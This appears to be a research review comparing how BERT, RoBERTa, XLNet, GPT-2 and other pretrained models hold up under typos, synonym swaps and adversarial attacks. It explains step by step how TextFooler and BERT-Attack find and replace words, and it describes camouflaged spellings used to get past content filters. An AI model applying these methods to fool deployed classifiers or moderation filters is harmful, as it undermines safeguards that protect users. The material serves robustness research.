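BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, which are mostly edited prose. Web pages contain far more misspellings, slang and unusual phrasing. A model pretrained on text that often has "definately" in place of "definitely" can learn similar vectors for both, and a classifier built on it will treat them alike. The amount of text could matter separately. A rare synonym such as "execrable" has to appear often enough for the model to learn that it is close in meaning to "terrible", and it will appear more often in ten times as much text.

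If the improvement comes from the variety of the training text, models trained on web text should do better on common misspellings than on random ones, because people rarely type something like "natuee". If it comes from the amount of text, it should appear mainly with rare synonyms, and adding more edited text of the same kind should also produce it.

The matched ELECTRA-Base and the released ELECTRA-Base++ differ mainly in data and length of training. If the two are equally robust, data is a poor explanation for differences between the released models. If ELECTRA-Base++ is clearly more robust, much of the apparent effect of replaced-token detection could come from data or longer training.

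### Tokenizer

A typo can turn one familiar token into several unrelated ones. BERT's WordPiece tokenizer takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the beginning of a word, then repeats the process on the rest. This works well for regular endings, as when "communicates" becomes "communicate" and "##s" (the hash signs mark a continuation). But in an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), WordPiece splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "##ue" and "##e". The network receives three vectors that have little to do with nature and has to infer the word from context.

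RoBERTa's tokenizer splits a word into bytes, including one for the preceding space, and joins neighbouring pieces according to a ranked list of merges learned from text. Suppose an invented list builds "nat" from its letters, then "ur", then "ure", and finally "nature". In "natuee" the "r" is missing, so the merging stops at "nat", "u", "e", "e". The real list may give other pieces, but any tokenizer that stores "nature" whole, even one that starts from bytes, loses that token when a letter changes.

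BERT's and RoBERTa's tokenizers can split unfamiliar words differently. In *difficulty in understanding the tokenizer used in roberta model*, a question on the programming forum Stack Overflow, Mr. NLP printed both tokenizers' output for "A Titan RTX has 24GB of VRAM". The cased version of BERT splits "RTX" into "R", "##T", "##X" and "VRAM" into "V", "##RA", "##M". RoBERTa keeps "RTX" whole and splits "VRAM" into "VR" and "AM". The sentence takes 12 tokens in BERT and 9 in RoBERTa.

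*TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers in language models, found that those storing whole words tend to be more vulnerable to character noise, because one wrong letter breaks a familiar token into an unfamiliar combination of tokens. RoBERTa's vocabulary is larger than BERT's and probably holds more whole words. The tokenizer explanation therefore predicts that BERT will handle typos in common words better than RoBERTa, whereas the data explanation predicts the opposite.

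RoBERTa's tokenizer also preserves differences that a robust classifier should ignore. *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary* (2021) compared small networks that were trained to recognise writers by their style and differed only in tokenizer. RoBERTa's tokenizer captured the most spelling variation, with separate encodings for "Cat", "CAT" and "caaats". These help identify a writer, but they give a sentiment classifier more versions of the same word to learn. A word's encoding also depends on whether a space precedes it, according to Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.tokenization_roberta*, so an attacker can change a token by deleting a space. RoBERTa's clearest advantage is with unusual characters, since WordPiece replaces a whole word with an "unknown" token if it can't match every part of it.

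Some splits do no damage. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), the typo "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "##ness", "##s", which leaves the stem intact. Which word contains the typo matters at least as much as how the word is split. In the same study, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.9% to 69.0% with one typo in the word that most influenced the loss, to 86.1% with one in a random word, and to 91.7% with one in the least influential word.

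A researcher can test whether the splitting itself causes the errors by artificially splitting correctly spelled words. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes such a control. The typo "youneg" becomes the two tokens "you" and "neg", so the control encodes the correct word "young" as "y" and "oung". If a classifier loses as much accuracy on the control as on typos, splitting is enough to explain the loss. If it loses almost none on the control, the missing or wrong letters cause the errors. The tokenizer explanation can't account for a gap between models when one common word is swapped for another, because both words stay whole.

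### Fine-tuning

Differences in fine-tuning can make two copies of the same pretrained network differ in robustness. A model fine-tuned on a small or repetitive dataset may learn to rely on a handful of words, such as "terrible" and "superb", because they are enough to lower the training loss. An attacker then needs to replace only those words. A higher learning rate or more passes over the data may also overwrite what the model learned about misspellings and synonyms in pretraining. Published classifiers often differ in all of these settings, so a difference in robustness between a BERT classifier and an ELECTRA classifier may have arisen during fine-tuning.

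If differences in robustness come mainly from fine-tuning, the ranking of models should change with the random seed, the training settings or the dataset. Suppose accuracy under attack ranges from 30% to 40% across ten fine-tuning runs of BERT and from 33% to 43% across ten runs of ELECTRA. A study with one run of each could easily find BERT ahead. If the ranking holds across seeds, settings and datasets, fine-tuning can't be the main cause.

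### Predictions for four comparisons

In the table, "better" means a lower attack success rate. The predictions are for base-sized models, except in the last column. Each prediction assumes that nothing outside its explanation affects robustness.

| Explanation | BERT against ELECTRA | BERT against RoBERTa | BERT against GPT-2 | Small against large in one family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | No difference | No difference | Gap varies with the position of the altered word | No difference |
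| Objective, if practice with replaced words helps | ELECTRA better on synonym swaps, less so on typos | Little difference | BERT slightly better, since it saw some random words | No difference |
| Objective, if sensitivity to replaced words hurts | ELECTRA worse on synonym swaps | Little difference | No clear prediction | No difference |
| Size | No difference | Almost none | Almost none for the smallest GPT-2; larger ones better | Large better |
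| Pretraining data | Released ELECTRA better; matched ELECTRA equal | RoBERTa better, mainly on common misspellings and rare synonyms | GPT-2 better, mainly on common misspellings | No difference |
| Tokenizer | No difference if BERT is uncased | RoBERTa worse on typos in common words, better on unusual characters, equal on swaps of common words | Same as for RoBERTa | No difference |
| Fine-tuning | Ranking changes with seed, settings or dataset | Ranking changes with seed, settings or dataset | Ranking changes with seed, settings or dataset | Ranking changes, with more variation for large models on small datasets |

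## Side-by-side tests with typos, dropped words and other fixed changes

The most direct way to compare released models is to fine-tune each on the same task and give them the same altered inputs. Moradi and Samwald did this in 2021 with the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which have the same number of layers and roughly 340 to 360 million parameters each. They also tested ELMo, an older model with 94 million parameters that builds each word's vector from its letters and combines the vectors with recurrent networks.

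### One small change per text

The models performed five tasks: classifying questions by the type of answer expected, judging the sentiment of film reviews, finding names in news stories, rating the similarity of two sentences, and selecting the sentence that answers a question. The table shows how many points BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet lost, in that order, when each text had at most one change. "Random letter edits" is the average for five perturbations: inserting, deleting, replacing, swapping and repeating a letter.

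| Task | Clean score | Random letter edits | Common misspelling | Synonym | Deleted word | Reordered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 90.4 / 93.1 / 92.0 | 13.4 / 14.7 / 14.3 | 32.0 / 32.6 / 30.5 | 24.7 / 19.9 / 19.3 | 15.3 / 16.9 / 15.8 | 15.9 / 14.6 / 8.9 |
| Sentiment | 92.2 / 94.0 / 93.1 | 15.3 / 16.7 / 15.5 | 30.2 / 30.0 / 27.5 | 24.7 / 19.8 / 19.0 | 18.5 / 19.5 / 18.4 | 15.8 / 16.5 / 9.3 |
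| Names | 92.6 / 93.3 / 92.7 | 10.6 / 10.8 / 10.6 | 21.3 / 21.5 / 21.1 | 18.5 / 18.8 / 18.8 | 11.2 / 11.0 / 10.8 | 21.9 / 22.2 / 17.9 |
| Sentence similarity | 82.5 / 83.9 / 83.3 | 9.3 / 10.0 / 9.9 | 13.9 / 14.4 / 15.4 | 13.1 / 13.9 / 13.5 | 9.9 / 9.8 / 10.0 | 10.5 / 10.0 / 8.0 |
| Answer selection | 91.6 / 94.9 / 93.4 | 10.4 / 12.2 / 11.1 | 23.0 / 22.4 / 21.9 | 20.1 / 16.8 / 16.1 | 13.2 / 15.0 / 14.2 | 14.9 / 15.9 / 7.6 |

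Random letter edits lowered RoBERTa's score the most in every task and BERT's the least, although XLNet matched BERT on names. But RoBERTa started from the highest clean scores, and after these edits it still had the highest score of the three in every task except sentiment. The gaps are also small. The question-type task has only 500 test questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is larger than any gap between the three models in that column. The fact that RoBERTa had the largest drop in all five tasks is better evidence than any single gap.

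ELMo lost only 7.0 points to random letter edits when classifying question types, about half as much as the others, and Moradi and Samwald credit its letter-based word vectors. RoBERTa's slightly larger losses also fit the tokenizer explanation, under which RoBERTa should handle typos in common words worse than BERT. The pretraining-data explanation fits less well. Under it, RoBERTa should have its clearest lead on common misspellings because it saw far more web text, but BERT and RoBERTa lost almost the same amount. Common misspellings also did much more damage than random letter edits, possibly because lists of common misspellings consist mostly of longer content words, while random typos often fall on words like "the".

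When words were replaced with synonyms, BERT lost about 5 points more than RoBERTa and XLNet on question types and sentiment, and 3 to 4 points more on answer selection. Moradi and Samwald suggest that larger pretraining corpora helped RoBERTa and XLNet. ELMo's result on question types is hard to explain this way, because it lost only 9.7 points and had the highest score of all four models, although its original corpus of about a billion words was smaller than BERT's. On names, however, ELMo lost 20.9 points, more than any of the transformers. The synonym scores come from 200 altered texts per task, which annotators had checked and relabelled where necessary, while the clean scores cover the whole test set, so some of the apparent loss may come from which texts passed the check.

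The models in the table differ most clearly when neighbouring words are swapped. XLNet lost the least in every task, and on answer selection it lost about half as much as BERT or RoBERTa. Moradi and Samwald suggest that permutation language modelling is responsible. This is plausible, although XLNet's pretraining varies only the order of prediction and includes no scrambled text. XLNet also encodes the distance between two words instead of each word's absolute position, which could explain the result equally well. Extra pretraining data is a less likely explanation because RoBERTa also had plenty of it and did no better than BERT.

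It's also unclear how many of the reordered texts were fair tests. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to judge samples of the altered texts. Letter edits, repeated words and changed verb forms left 94% of texts understandable with the same meaning. For deletions, synonyms, negations and reorderings, only 39% still made sense and fitted the original label, and 49% no longer made sense. The researchers filtered the deletions, synonyms and negations before testing the models, but not the reorderings.

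The ranking also depended on the number of changes. With one word-level change per text, RoBERTa lost more on average than BERT and XLNet in all five tasks. With up to four changes, RoBERTa lost less than BERT in four of the five tasks.

### Decoy sentences and heavier noise

A year earlier, *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) tested the same three large models on two other tasks. In the inference task, the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In the question-answering task, it finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The table gives each model's clean score and the percentage of that score it lost on the changed text. On a fixed test set, this percentage only approximates an attack success rate.

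| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inference: clean accuracy** | 86.0 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 28.8% | 28.5% | 20.4% |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 33.4% | 34.4% | 32.7% |
| One misspelt word in the hypothesis | 7.6% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| **Question answering: clean exact-match score** | 82.5 | 85.8 | 85.2 |
| One decoy sentence added to the passage | 21.7% | 18.1% | 20.5% |
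| The most damaging of several decoys | 32.2% | 28.3% | 27.7% |
| Two letters swapped in every word | 59.0% | 46.3% | 49.5% |
| A keyboard typo in every word | 72.0% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| People's real misspellings, wherever available | 42.2% | 36.0% | 32.6% |

RoBERTa lost less performance than BERT in every test with spelling errors, the reverse of Moradi and Samwald's result for random letter edits. Heavier noise cannot fully explain this difference, because the inference test altered only one word. Unless one team used the cased BERT and the other the uncased, both started from the same pretrained networks, so pretraining and tokenizers alone cannot explain the reversal. The tasks and fine-tuning also differed. The newer result comes from much smaller test sets, since the standard test sets for inference and question answering have about 10,000 items each.

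Aspillaga and colleagues suspect that the models handle real misspellings better because their pretraining data contained them. If this also explained RoBERTa's advantage over BERT, the advantage should be largest on real misspellings, but it was about 6 percentage points there and 13 on randomly swapped letters. XLNet's results fit the explanation a little better, with an advantage over BERT of nearly 10 points on real misspellings and 4 on keyboard typos.

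Models with similar accuracy can make different errors. When "and false is not true" was added, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa all had an accuracy of 57% to 60% on natural language inference. BERT and XLNet mostly mistook hypotheses that followed from the premise for neutral ones, whereas RoBERTa mostly mistook neutral hypotheses for ones that followed. The drop in accuracy did not grow with the amount of added text. Adding "and true is true" once cut XLNet's accuracy by about 20%, but repeating the phrase several times brought accuracy almost back to its original level.

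### GPT-2 and the stability of representations

*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) added GPT-2 to these comparisons. The study compared the smallest GPT-2 with BERT-Base and T5-Base on classification tasks from GLUE. T5 is a Google model in which a bidirectional encoder reads the text and a left-to-right decoder writes the answer. The study used eight perturbations: dropping nouns, verbs, the first word or the last word; swapping words; changing characters with a probability of 0.10; adding irrelevant words; and switching the gender of words.

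If $m_c$ is a model's clean score and $m_p$ its score on the altered inputs, then its robustness score is

$$1 - \frac{m_c - m_p}{m_c} = \frac{m_p}{m_c}$$

so a score of 1 means no loss. By this measure Neerudu and colleagues ranked GPT-2 first, T5 second and BERT last.

Some of GPT-2's advantage comes from tasks that it had barely learned. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, BERT's robustness score under character changes was 0.43 and GPT-2's was 0.97. But GPT-2's clean accuracy was only 72.1%, compared with BERT's 83.1%. A classifier that always answers "paraphrase" would be right on about two-thirds of the MRPC pairs and have a perfect robustness score of 1. On RTE, a small inference task with two labels, GPT-2's clean accuracy was 56.7%, not far above chance, and its robustness scores were all close to 1.

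Dropped verbs cause a different problem on CoLA, where models judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Dropping a verb usually makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so a model that notices should change its answer, but this counts as a failure in the robustness score. BERT's score of 0.05 after dropped verbs, compared with GPT-2's 0.24, may even mean that BERT is better at judging grammar.

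The better evidence for GPT-2 comes from tasks that both it and BERT had learned. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, clean accuracy was 88.8% for BERT and 87.7% for GPT-2. With changed characters, the robustness scores imply accuracies of about 78% for BERT and 83% for GPT-2. On sentiment, they imply about 78.5% for both. On STS-B, which rates sentence similarity, GPT-2 had both the lower clean score and the lower robustness score. GPT-2 therefore had an advantage in some tests, but not consistently. Fine-tuning also differed, because Neerudu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves but downloaded BERT classifiers that other people had fine-tuned.

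The study also measured the models' representations, meaning the vectors that each layer computes for a text. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) tests whether two networks agree about which texts are similar. Suppose that $X$ holds one network's vectors for $n$ texts, one per row, and $Y$ holds the other's. The matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then contain the similarity of every pair of texts according to each network. Centring adjusts each matrix so that every row and column averages zero. If $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ are the centred matrices, then

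$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{K}_{ij}\,\tilde{L}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{K}_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{L}_{ij}^2}}$$

The numerator sums the products of matching entries, and the denominator removes the effect of scale. CKA is 1 if the two networks have the same pattern of similarities and 0 if their patterns have nothing in common. When each vector is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. If one network gives three reviews the values −1, 0 and 1 and the other gives them −1, 1 and 0, the correlation is 0.5 and CKA is 0.25.

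Similarity through inverted representations (STIR) tests whether two networks ignore the same differences between texts. One first finds a set of texts $X'$ that network $m_1$ represents almost exactly as it represents $X$, and then checks whether network $m_2$ also represents them alike:

$$\text{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1, X) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'} \text{CKA}\big(m_2(X), m_2(X')\big)$$

The sum runs over $k$ such sets, and Neerudu and colleagues used 20. The measure is asymmetric. For example, if $m_1$ ignores capital letters and $m_2$ does not, texts that have the same representation in $m_1$ may have different representations in $m_2$.

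In this study, however, both measures compared a pretrained model with its own fine-tuned copy on unaltered text. Fine-tuning changed the representations mostly in the later layers, and in fewer layers of GPT-2 than of BERT, but these comparisons don't show how much typos change the representations. The claim that GPT-2's representations are the most robust is therefore based on the robustness scores, which describe predictions. A direct test would compute CKA between the same model's representations of clean and altered texts.

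Representations that changed little during fine-tuning did not guarantee stable predictions either. Fine-tuning changed BERT's and GPT-2's representations least on RTE and on WNLI, a small pronoun task, probably because neither model learned much from these datasets. Yet dropping nouns reduced BERT's accuracy on RTE to 0.84 times its clean value, while GPT-2's was 1.01 times.

### Camouflaged words and noisy labels

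In *Camouflage Is All You Need*, Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2024) tested disguises that people use to get past content filters, such as "0ff3ns1v3" or "f-a-k-e n-e-w-s". Their program picks out a text's keywords and replaces letters with similar symbols or inserts punctuation. At the hardest level, it also reorders syllables. The program does not query the classifier, so the test set is fixed, though it is more damaging than random typos would be.

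The study compared BERT-Base (110 million parameters), the decoder Pythia (410 million) and the encoder-decoder mBART (610 million). On offensive tweets, BERT lost 8% of its clean score on average, mBART 10% and Pythia 12%. On false claims about COVID-19, the order of BERT and Pythia reversed, with Pythia losing 10%, BERT 12% and mBART 15%. mBART lost the most on the false claims even though it was the largest model and was pretrained to restore corrupted text, which might be expected to help. Many readers would struggle to follow the hardest texts, so some may not be valid adversarial examples.

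Fine-tuning on some camouflaged examples mattered more than the choice of model. On the false claims, each of the three models had at least one version with an average drop of only 2%. Some of these versions also scored almost as well on clean text, with BERT falling from 0.968 to 0.952 and mBART from 0.957 to 0.954.

*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) reports that pretrained transformers can do worse than older models on noisy data. The noise was in the training labels and the test texts were unaltered, so the result is not direct evidence about typos or synonyms. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, RoBERTa-Large's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.7% and BERT-Base's from 91.4% to 80.4%, while a recurrent network's fell only from 86.3% to 82.9%. A model that added up word vectors barely changed, going from 80.8% to 80.5%. RoBERTa-Large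 lost more accuracy than either older model but remained the most accurate. Mishra and colleagues nonetheless ranked it below BERT-Base on their robustness measure, which divides the change in label noise by the change in accuracy and so becomes very large when accuracy hardly changes.

### Newer tests

More recent studies mostly test multilingual and much larger models. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, fine-tuned nine models and inserted misspellings they had collected from Wikipedia's edit history. Averaged over tasks and languages, the encoder-decoder mT5 lost 2.3 to 3.0 points depending on its size. The encoders XLM-R (a multilingual RoBERTa) and multilingual BERT lost 3.3 and 3.6 points, and the decoders Falcon and BLOOM lost 3.7 and 4.3. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to mT5's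 larger amount of training data and secondly to the decoders' left-to-right design.

But the averages for Falcon and BLOOM cover fewer languages, and the ranking changes when the comparison is limited to one language and task. On English inference, multilingual BERT lost 10.6 points and XLM-R 9.6, while BLOOM lost 7.1 and Falcon 6.1. The decoders did badly at finding names, which requires labelling each word separately. A left-to-right model has to label a misspelt name without seeing the words after it, so the attention pattern may well matter more there than in classifying a whole text. However, the decoders had 7 billion parameters and the encoders fewer than 300 million.

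Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Text*, reached the opposite conclusion about decoders in a similar task, which was to find and classify the words that report events in Bangla news. Simulated typing errors in 10% to 40% of words lowered the score of the decoder Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) by 3.0 points, that of XLM-R Large by 9.2 and that of BanglaBERT Large by 18.7. But XLM-R scored higher than Llama both without the errors (70.6 compared with 57.6) and with them (61.4 compared with 54.6), so it is the better choice of the two for misspelt Bangla news, despite its larger loss.

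The comparison between BanglaBERT and XLM-R is somewhat relevant to ELECTRA, because BanglaBERT is usually described as an ELECTRA-style model, trained by replaced-token detection, whereas XLM-R was trained by masked language modelling. If this is right, spelling errors hurt the model trained to detect replaced words twice as much. But the two models also differ in size, pretraining data and vocabulary, and BanglaBERT's single-language vocabulary probably contains more whole Bangla words that a typo can break up.

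Sijan and colleagues also separated errors in the event word from errors in the surrounding text. The larger decoders clearly beat the encoders when the event word was misspelt. When only the surrounding words were misspelt, most differences were no longer statistically significant, and XLM-R often beat the smaller decoders. Fine-tuning on one kind of noise gave little protection against another. Adding speech-recognition transcripts to the training data raised BanglaBERT Large's score on such transcripts from 58.3 to 69.4, but its score on typing errors only from 50.3 to 52.4.

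The way a test distributes its errors can also exaggerate fragility. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) tested a classifier built on XLM-R that had to distinguish Korean essays written by people from those written by language models. It was very accurate on clean text, but its accuracy fell almost to chance once the typo rate passed 3%. But the test added typos only to the machine-written essays. Since people make typos, a misspelt essay may reasonably look more human, so the result isn't a general measure of tolerance for typos.

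The effect of typos on large language models also depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that 10% noise hardly changed Qwen's accuracy on inference. On mathematical word problems, 70% noise reduced its accuracy from about 40% to 27%. A robustness ranking from one task may therefore not hold for another.

### Why a ranking does not identify a cause

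Suppose that $r$ is a model's robustness on some test and that each difference between RoBERTa and BERT contributes separately to it. Then

$$r_{\text{RoBERTa}} - r_{\text{BERT}} = \Delta_{\text{data}} + \Delta_{\text{tokenizer}} + \Delta_{\text{objective}} + \Delta_{\text{training}}$$

where the objective term covers next-sentence prediction and the training term covers batch size, sequence length and fine-tuning. A side-by-side test measures only the left-hand side. A gap of 5 points could consist of 5 points from data and nothing else, or of 8 points from data and −3 from the tokenizer. Testing more texts makes the estimate of the gap more precise but does not help to divide it up. Adding XLNet gives one more equation and several more unknowns, such as permutation language modelling and the encoding of distance.

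Comparing results across perturbations can help rule out explanations, because the explanations predict different patterns. For example, if RoBERTa beats BERT when one common word replaces another, the tokenizer is probably not the cause. But this reasoning only works if the pattern is stable. RoBERTa and BERT ranked in opposite orders on typos in two studies of the same large models, and the ranking of encoders and decoders changed between datasets. XLNet's lead on reordered words held across five tasks, but all five come from one study.

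### Why random noise does not predict attacks

Tests with random noise estimate the share of possible changes that make a model err, but an attacker who searches needs to find only one such change. For a text $x$ that the model classifies correctly, let $p(x)$ be the fraction of allowed changes that would cause an error. One random change causes an error at the average rate $\mathbb{E}[p(x)]$, while an attacker who can try every allowed change succeeds at the rate $\Pr[p(x) > 0]$.

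The error rate under random typos and the success rate of an attacker who tries every word can rank models in opposite orders. In an invented example, every text has 20 words and one is misspelled. Model A has one vulnerable word in every text. Model B has ten vulnerable words in a fifth of its texts and none in the rest. A random typo causes an error 5% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B, so A looks more robust. An attacker who tries each word succeeds on every text with A but on only 20% of texts with B.

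Aspillaga and colleagues' tests with decoy sentences show a small version of this effect. With one fixed decoy per passage, RoBERTa scored 2.6 points higher than XLNet. When the test used whichever of several candidate decoys lowered the score most, RoBERTa lost another 8.8 points and XLNet lost another 6.1, which left XLNet 0.1 points ahead.

Adversarial examples found by searching against one model may be easy for another. Aspillaga and colleagues also tested models with added sentences that an automatic search had built word by word to lower a different model's confidence. An older recurrent network lost 41% of its score on these, while the three transformers lost only 8% to 14%. The AdvGLUE benchmark also reuses attacks on surrogate models. People checked its altered texts, but the examples are still not adapted to each new model.

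## Attacks run against each model separately

Researchers have to attack each model separately to estimate how badly it can fail. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to alter long film reviews until a recurrent network misclassified them, then gave the same altered reviews to BERT, which classified 87.9% of them correctly. When they ran the attack against BERT itself, its accuracy fell to 13.6%.

### How TextFooler and BERT-Attack work

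TextFooler begins by finding the words that matter most to the model under attack. It deletes each word in turn and records the change in the model's confidence. If $F_Y(X)$ is the confidence in the correct label $Y$ for a text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$, then the word's influence is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Suppose a model is 98% confident that "The acting is terrible and the plot drags" is negative. If deleting "terrible" lowers its confidence to 70% and deleting "drags" lowers it to 90%, the words' influences are 0.28 and 0.08. When deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence in the new label to that word's influence, which moves the word up the ranking.

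The attack ignores function words such as "the" and works through the others in order of influence. For each word, it takes these steps:

1. It collects up to 50 candidate synonyms, using word vectors designed to place synonyms close together.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that change the text's meaning too much, as measured by a separate sentence-encoding network.
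4. If any candidate changes the predicted label, it keeps the one that leaves the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

The attack is much weaker without the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of each text but chose the words at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On news topics, it was 80.8%, compared with 12.5%.

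BERT-Attack is similar, but it takes its substitutes from BERT's masked language model instead of a list of synonyms (Nguyen and Luu, 2022, *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*). For each position, it tries the words to which BERT assigns the highest probability. These words usually fit the sentence, but they may not be synonyms. For example, both "terrible" and "brilliant" are plausible after "the plot is", so the attack relies heavily on its similarity check to preserve the meaning.

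### A reported success rate of zero

In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) reported that TextFooler reduced BERT-Base's accuracy from 48% to 3%, a success rate of 93.75%, while attacks on RoBERTa-Base and on Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, never succeeded. Their experiment does not justify their conclusion that RoBERTa and Flan-T5 were much more robust than BERT.

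Before the attack, BERT's accuracy in the test by Gidatkar and colleagues was 48%, about chance level. The task was SST-2, in which a model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Fine-tuned BERT-Base had a clean accuracy of 91.54% on SST-2 in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) and 92.09% in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025). Gidatkar and colleagues describe no fine-tuning. Without it, the weights that convert BERT's output into a label would be random, which would explain the low accuracy.

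The samples were also small. TextFooler attacked the 48 texts out of 100 that BERT had classified correctly and changed BERT's prediction on 45. The RoBERTa result is based on only seven attacks, because RoBERTa had already misclassified 13 of its 20 texts. Its clean accuracy was therefore 35%, although the paper's summary of results gives 20%. If BERT-Attack's true success rate against RoBERTa were 35%, all seven attacks would still fail about 5% of the time.

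The comparison also used different attacks for the two models. BERT's headline result comes from TextFooler and RoBERTa's from BERT-Attack. The tasks may have differed too, since the description of the experiment assigns BERT to sentiment classification and RoBERTa to question answering. Gidatkar and colleagues also ran BERT-Attack against BERT, and it succeeded in all seven attempts, compared with none against RoBERTa. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the cause may not be robustness.

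A classifier that always gives the same answer also has an attack success rate of zero. If it labels all 20 texts "positive" and seven of them are positive, its accuracy is 35% both before and after the attack. A model without fine-tuning could easily behave like this, because its random output weights may favour one label for nearly every text. Gidatkar and colleagues don't report how often each model gave each answer, so they don't rule this out. They also treat the 240 queries per text in the RoBERTa test as computation that its robustness requires, but the attacker makes those queries. Against a constant classifier, the attacker's search would always run to the end without finding anything.

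### BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet under the same attacks

Papers that propose defences usually report attacks on an ordinary fine-tuned model as a baseline. These baselines are useful for comparing models when one team runs the same attacks against several. Nguyen and Luu attacked the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet using 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. They used TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS. PWWS also swaps words for synonyms but ranks the swaps differently. The table gives the accuracies of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, in that order, without any defence.

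| Dataset | Clean accuracy | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 94.4 / 95.0 / 94.8 | 39.2 / 44.1 / 34.4 | 27.9 / 34.5 / 28.0 | 39.0 / 44.5 / 37.9 |
| Long film reviews | 92.2 / 93.2 / 93.6 | 6.5 / 4.4 / 7.1 | 2.3 / 1.0 / 2.3 | 1.0 / 0.1 / 1.4 |
| Business reviews | 95.3 / 96.6 / 96.2 | 13.7 / 37.0 / 28.0 | 10.5 / 20.1 / 14.0 | 2.8 / 9.0 / 7.2 |

RoBERTa was the most robust of the three models on news topics and business reviews under every attack. On long film reviews it came last, and BERT-Attack reduced its accuracy almost to zero, but all three models did so badly there that their order means little. The models' clean accuracies were close, so ranking them by attack success rate gives nearly the same order. TextFooler's success rate on news topics was about 70% against BERT and XLNet and 64% against RoBERTa.

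RoBERTa's lead over BERT on word swaps fits the pretraining-data explanation better than the tokenizer explanation, but longer training or larger batches could also explain it.

XLNet had no consistent advantage over BERT. Under PWWS, it did much better than BERT on business reviews but worse on news topics. If practice at predicting words from varied contexts protected XLNet against substitutions in general, it should have led on both. Its lead on business reviews could also come from extra pretraining data, unless Nguyen and Luu used a checkpoint trained only on BERT's corpora.

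These comparisons report one result per model, so they don't show how much fine-tuning affects robustness. Other results suggest that the effect can be large. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, BERT-Base kept 6.6% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.5% after fine-tuning with a modified form of label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. Wang and colleagues found a larger improvement with the same method, from 6.3% to 18.1%. Both gains exceed RoBERTa's 6.6-point lead over BERT on news topics under TextFooler, although the datasets differ.

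Wang and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model that Alibaba released in 2024, although they did not set out to compare models. On SST-2, Qwen2.5's clean accuracy was 93.5% and BERT-Base's was 92.1%. TextFooler reduced these to 5.7% and 6.3%. Qwen2.5 did better than BERT under PWWS (16.9% compared with 13.8%) and under TextBugger, an attack that mixes typos with word swaps (34.7% compared with 30.4%). Qwen2.5 is much newer than BERT, has a different attention pattern and pretraining objective, and was trained on far more data, yet it was only slightly harder to attack. Some of these differences may have offset others.

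### How the attacker's limits can change a ranking

The same attack on the same model can give very different results in different studies. Jin and colleagues measured BERT-Base's accuracy under TextFooler at 12.5% on news topics, while Nguyen and Luu measured 27.9%. On long film reviews, Jin and colleagues measured the higher accuracy, 13.6% compared with 2.3%.

The similarity threshold probably explains much of the difference on news topics. Nguyen and Luu required a similarity of at least 0.84 between the altered text and the original. In the earlier study, the average similarity was only 0.57 for altered news items but 0.86 for altered film reviews, so a threshold of 0.84 would rule out many of the changes to news items but far fewer of those to reviews. The threshold cannot explain why BERT did worse on film reviews in the later study, which also limited changes to 10% of the words.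 Differences in fine-tuning, in the attack software or in how the teams shortened long reviews may explain that result.

A threshold can also change which model comes out ahead. Suppose that $s(x)$ is the highest similarity at which an attack can overturn a correct prediction on the text $x$, and $q(x)$ is the number of queries it needs. If we ignore the way that limits redirect the search, accuracy under attack with a similarity threshold $\epsilon$ and a budget of $B$ queries is

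$$A(\epsilon, B) = C - \Pr[s(x) \geq \epsilon \text{ and } q(x) \leq B]$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy and the probability covers all test texts, counting only those that the model initially classifies correctly.

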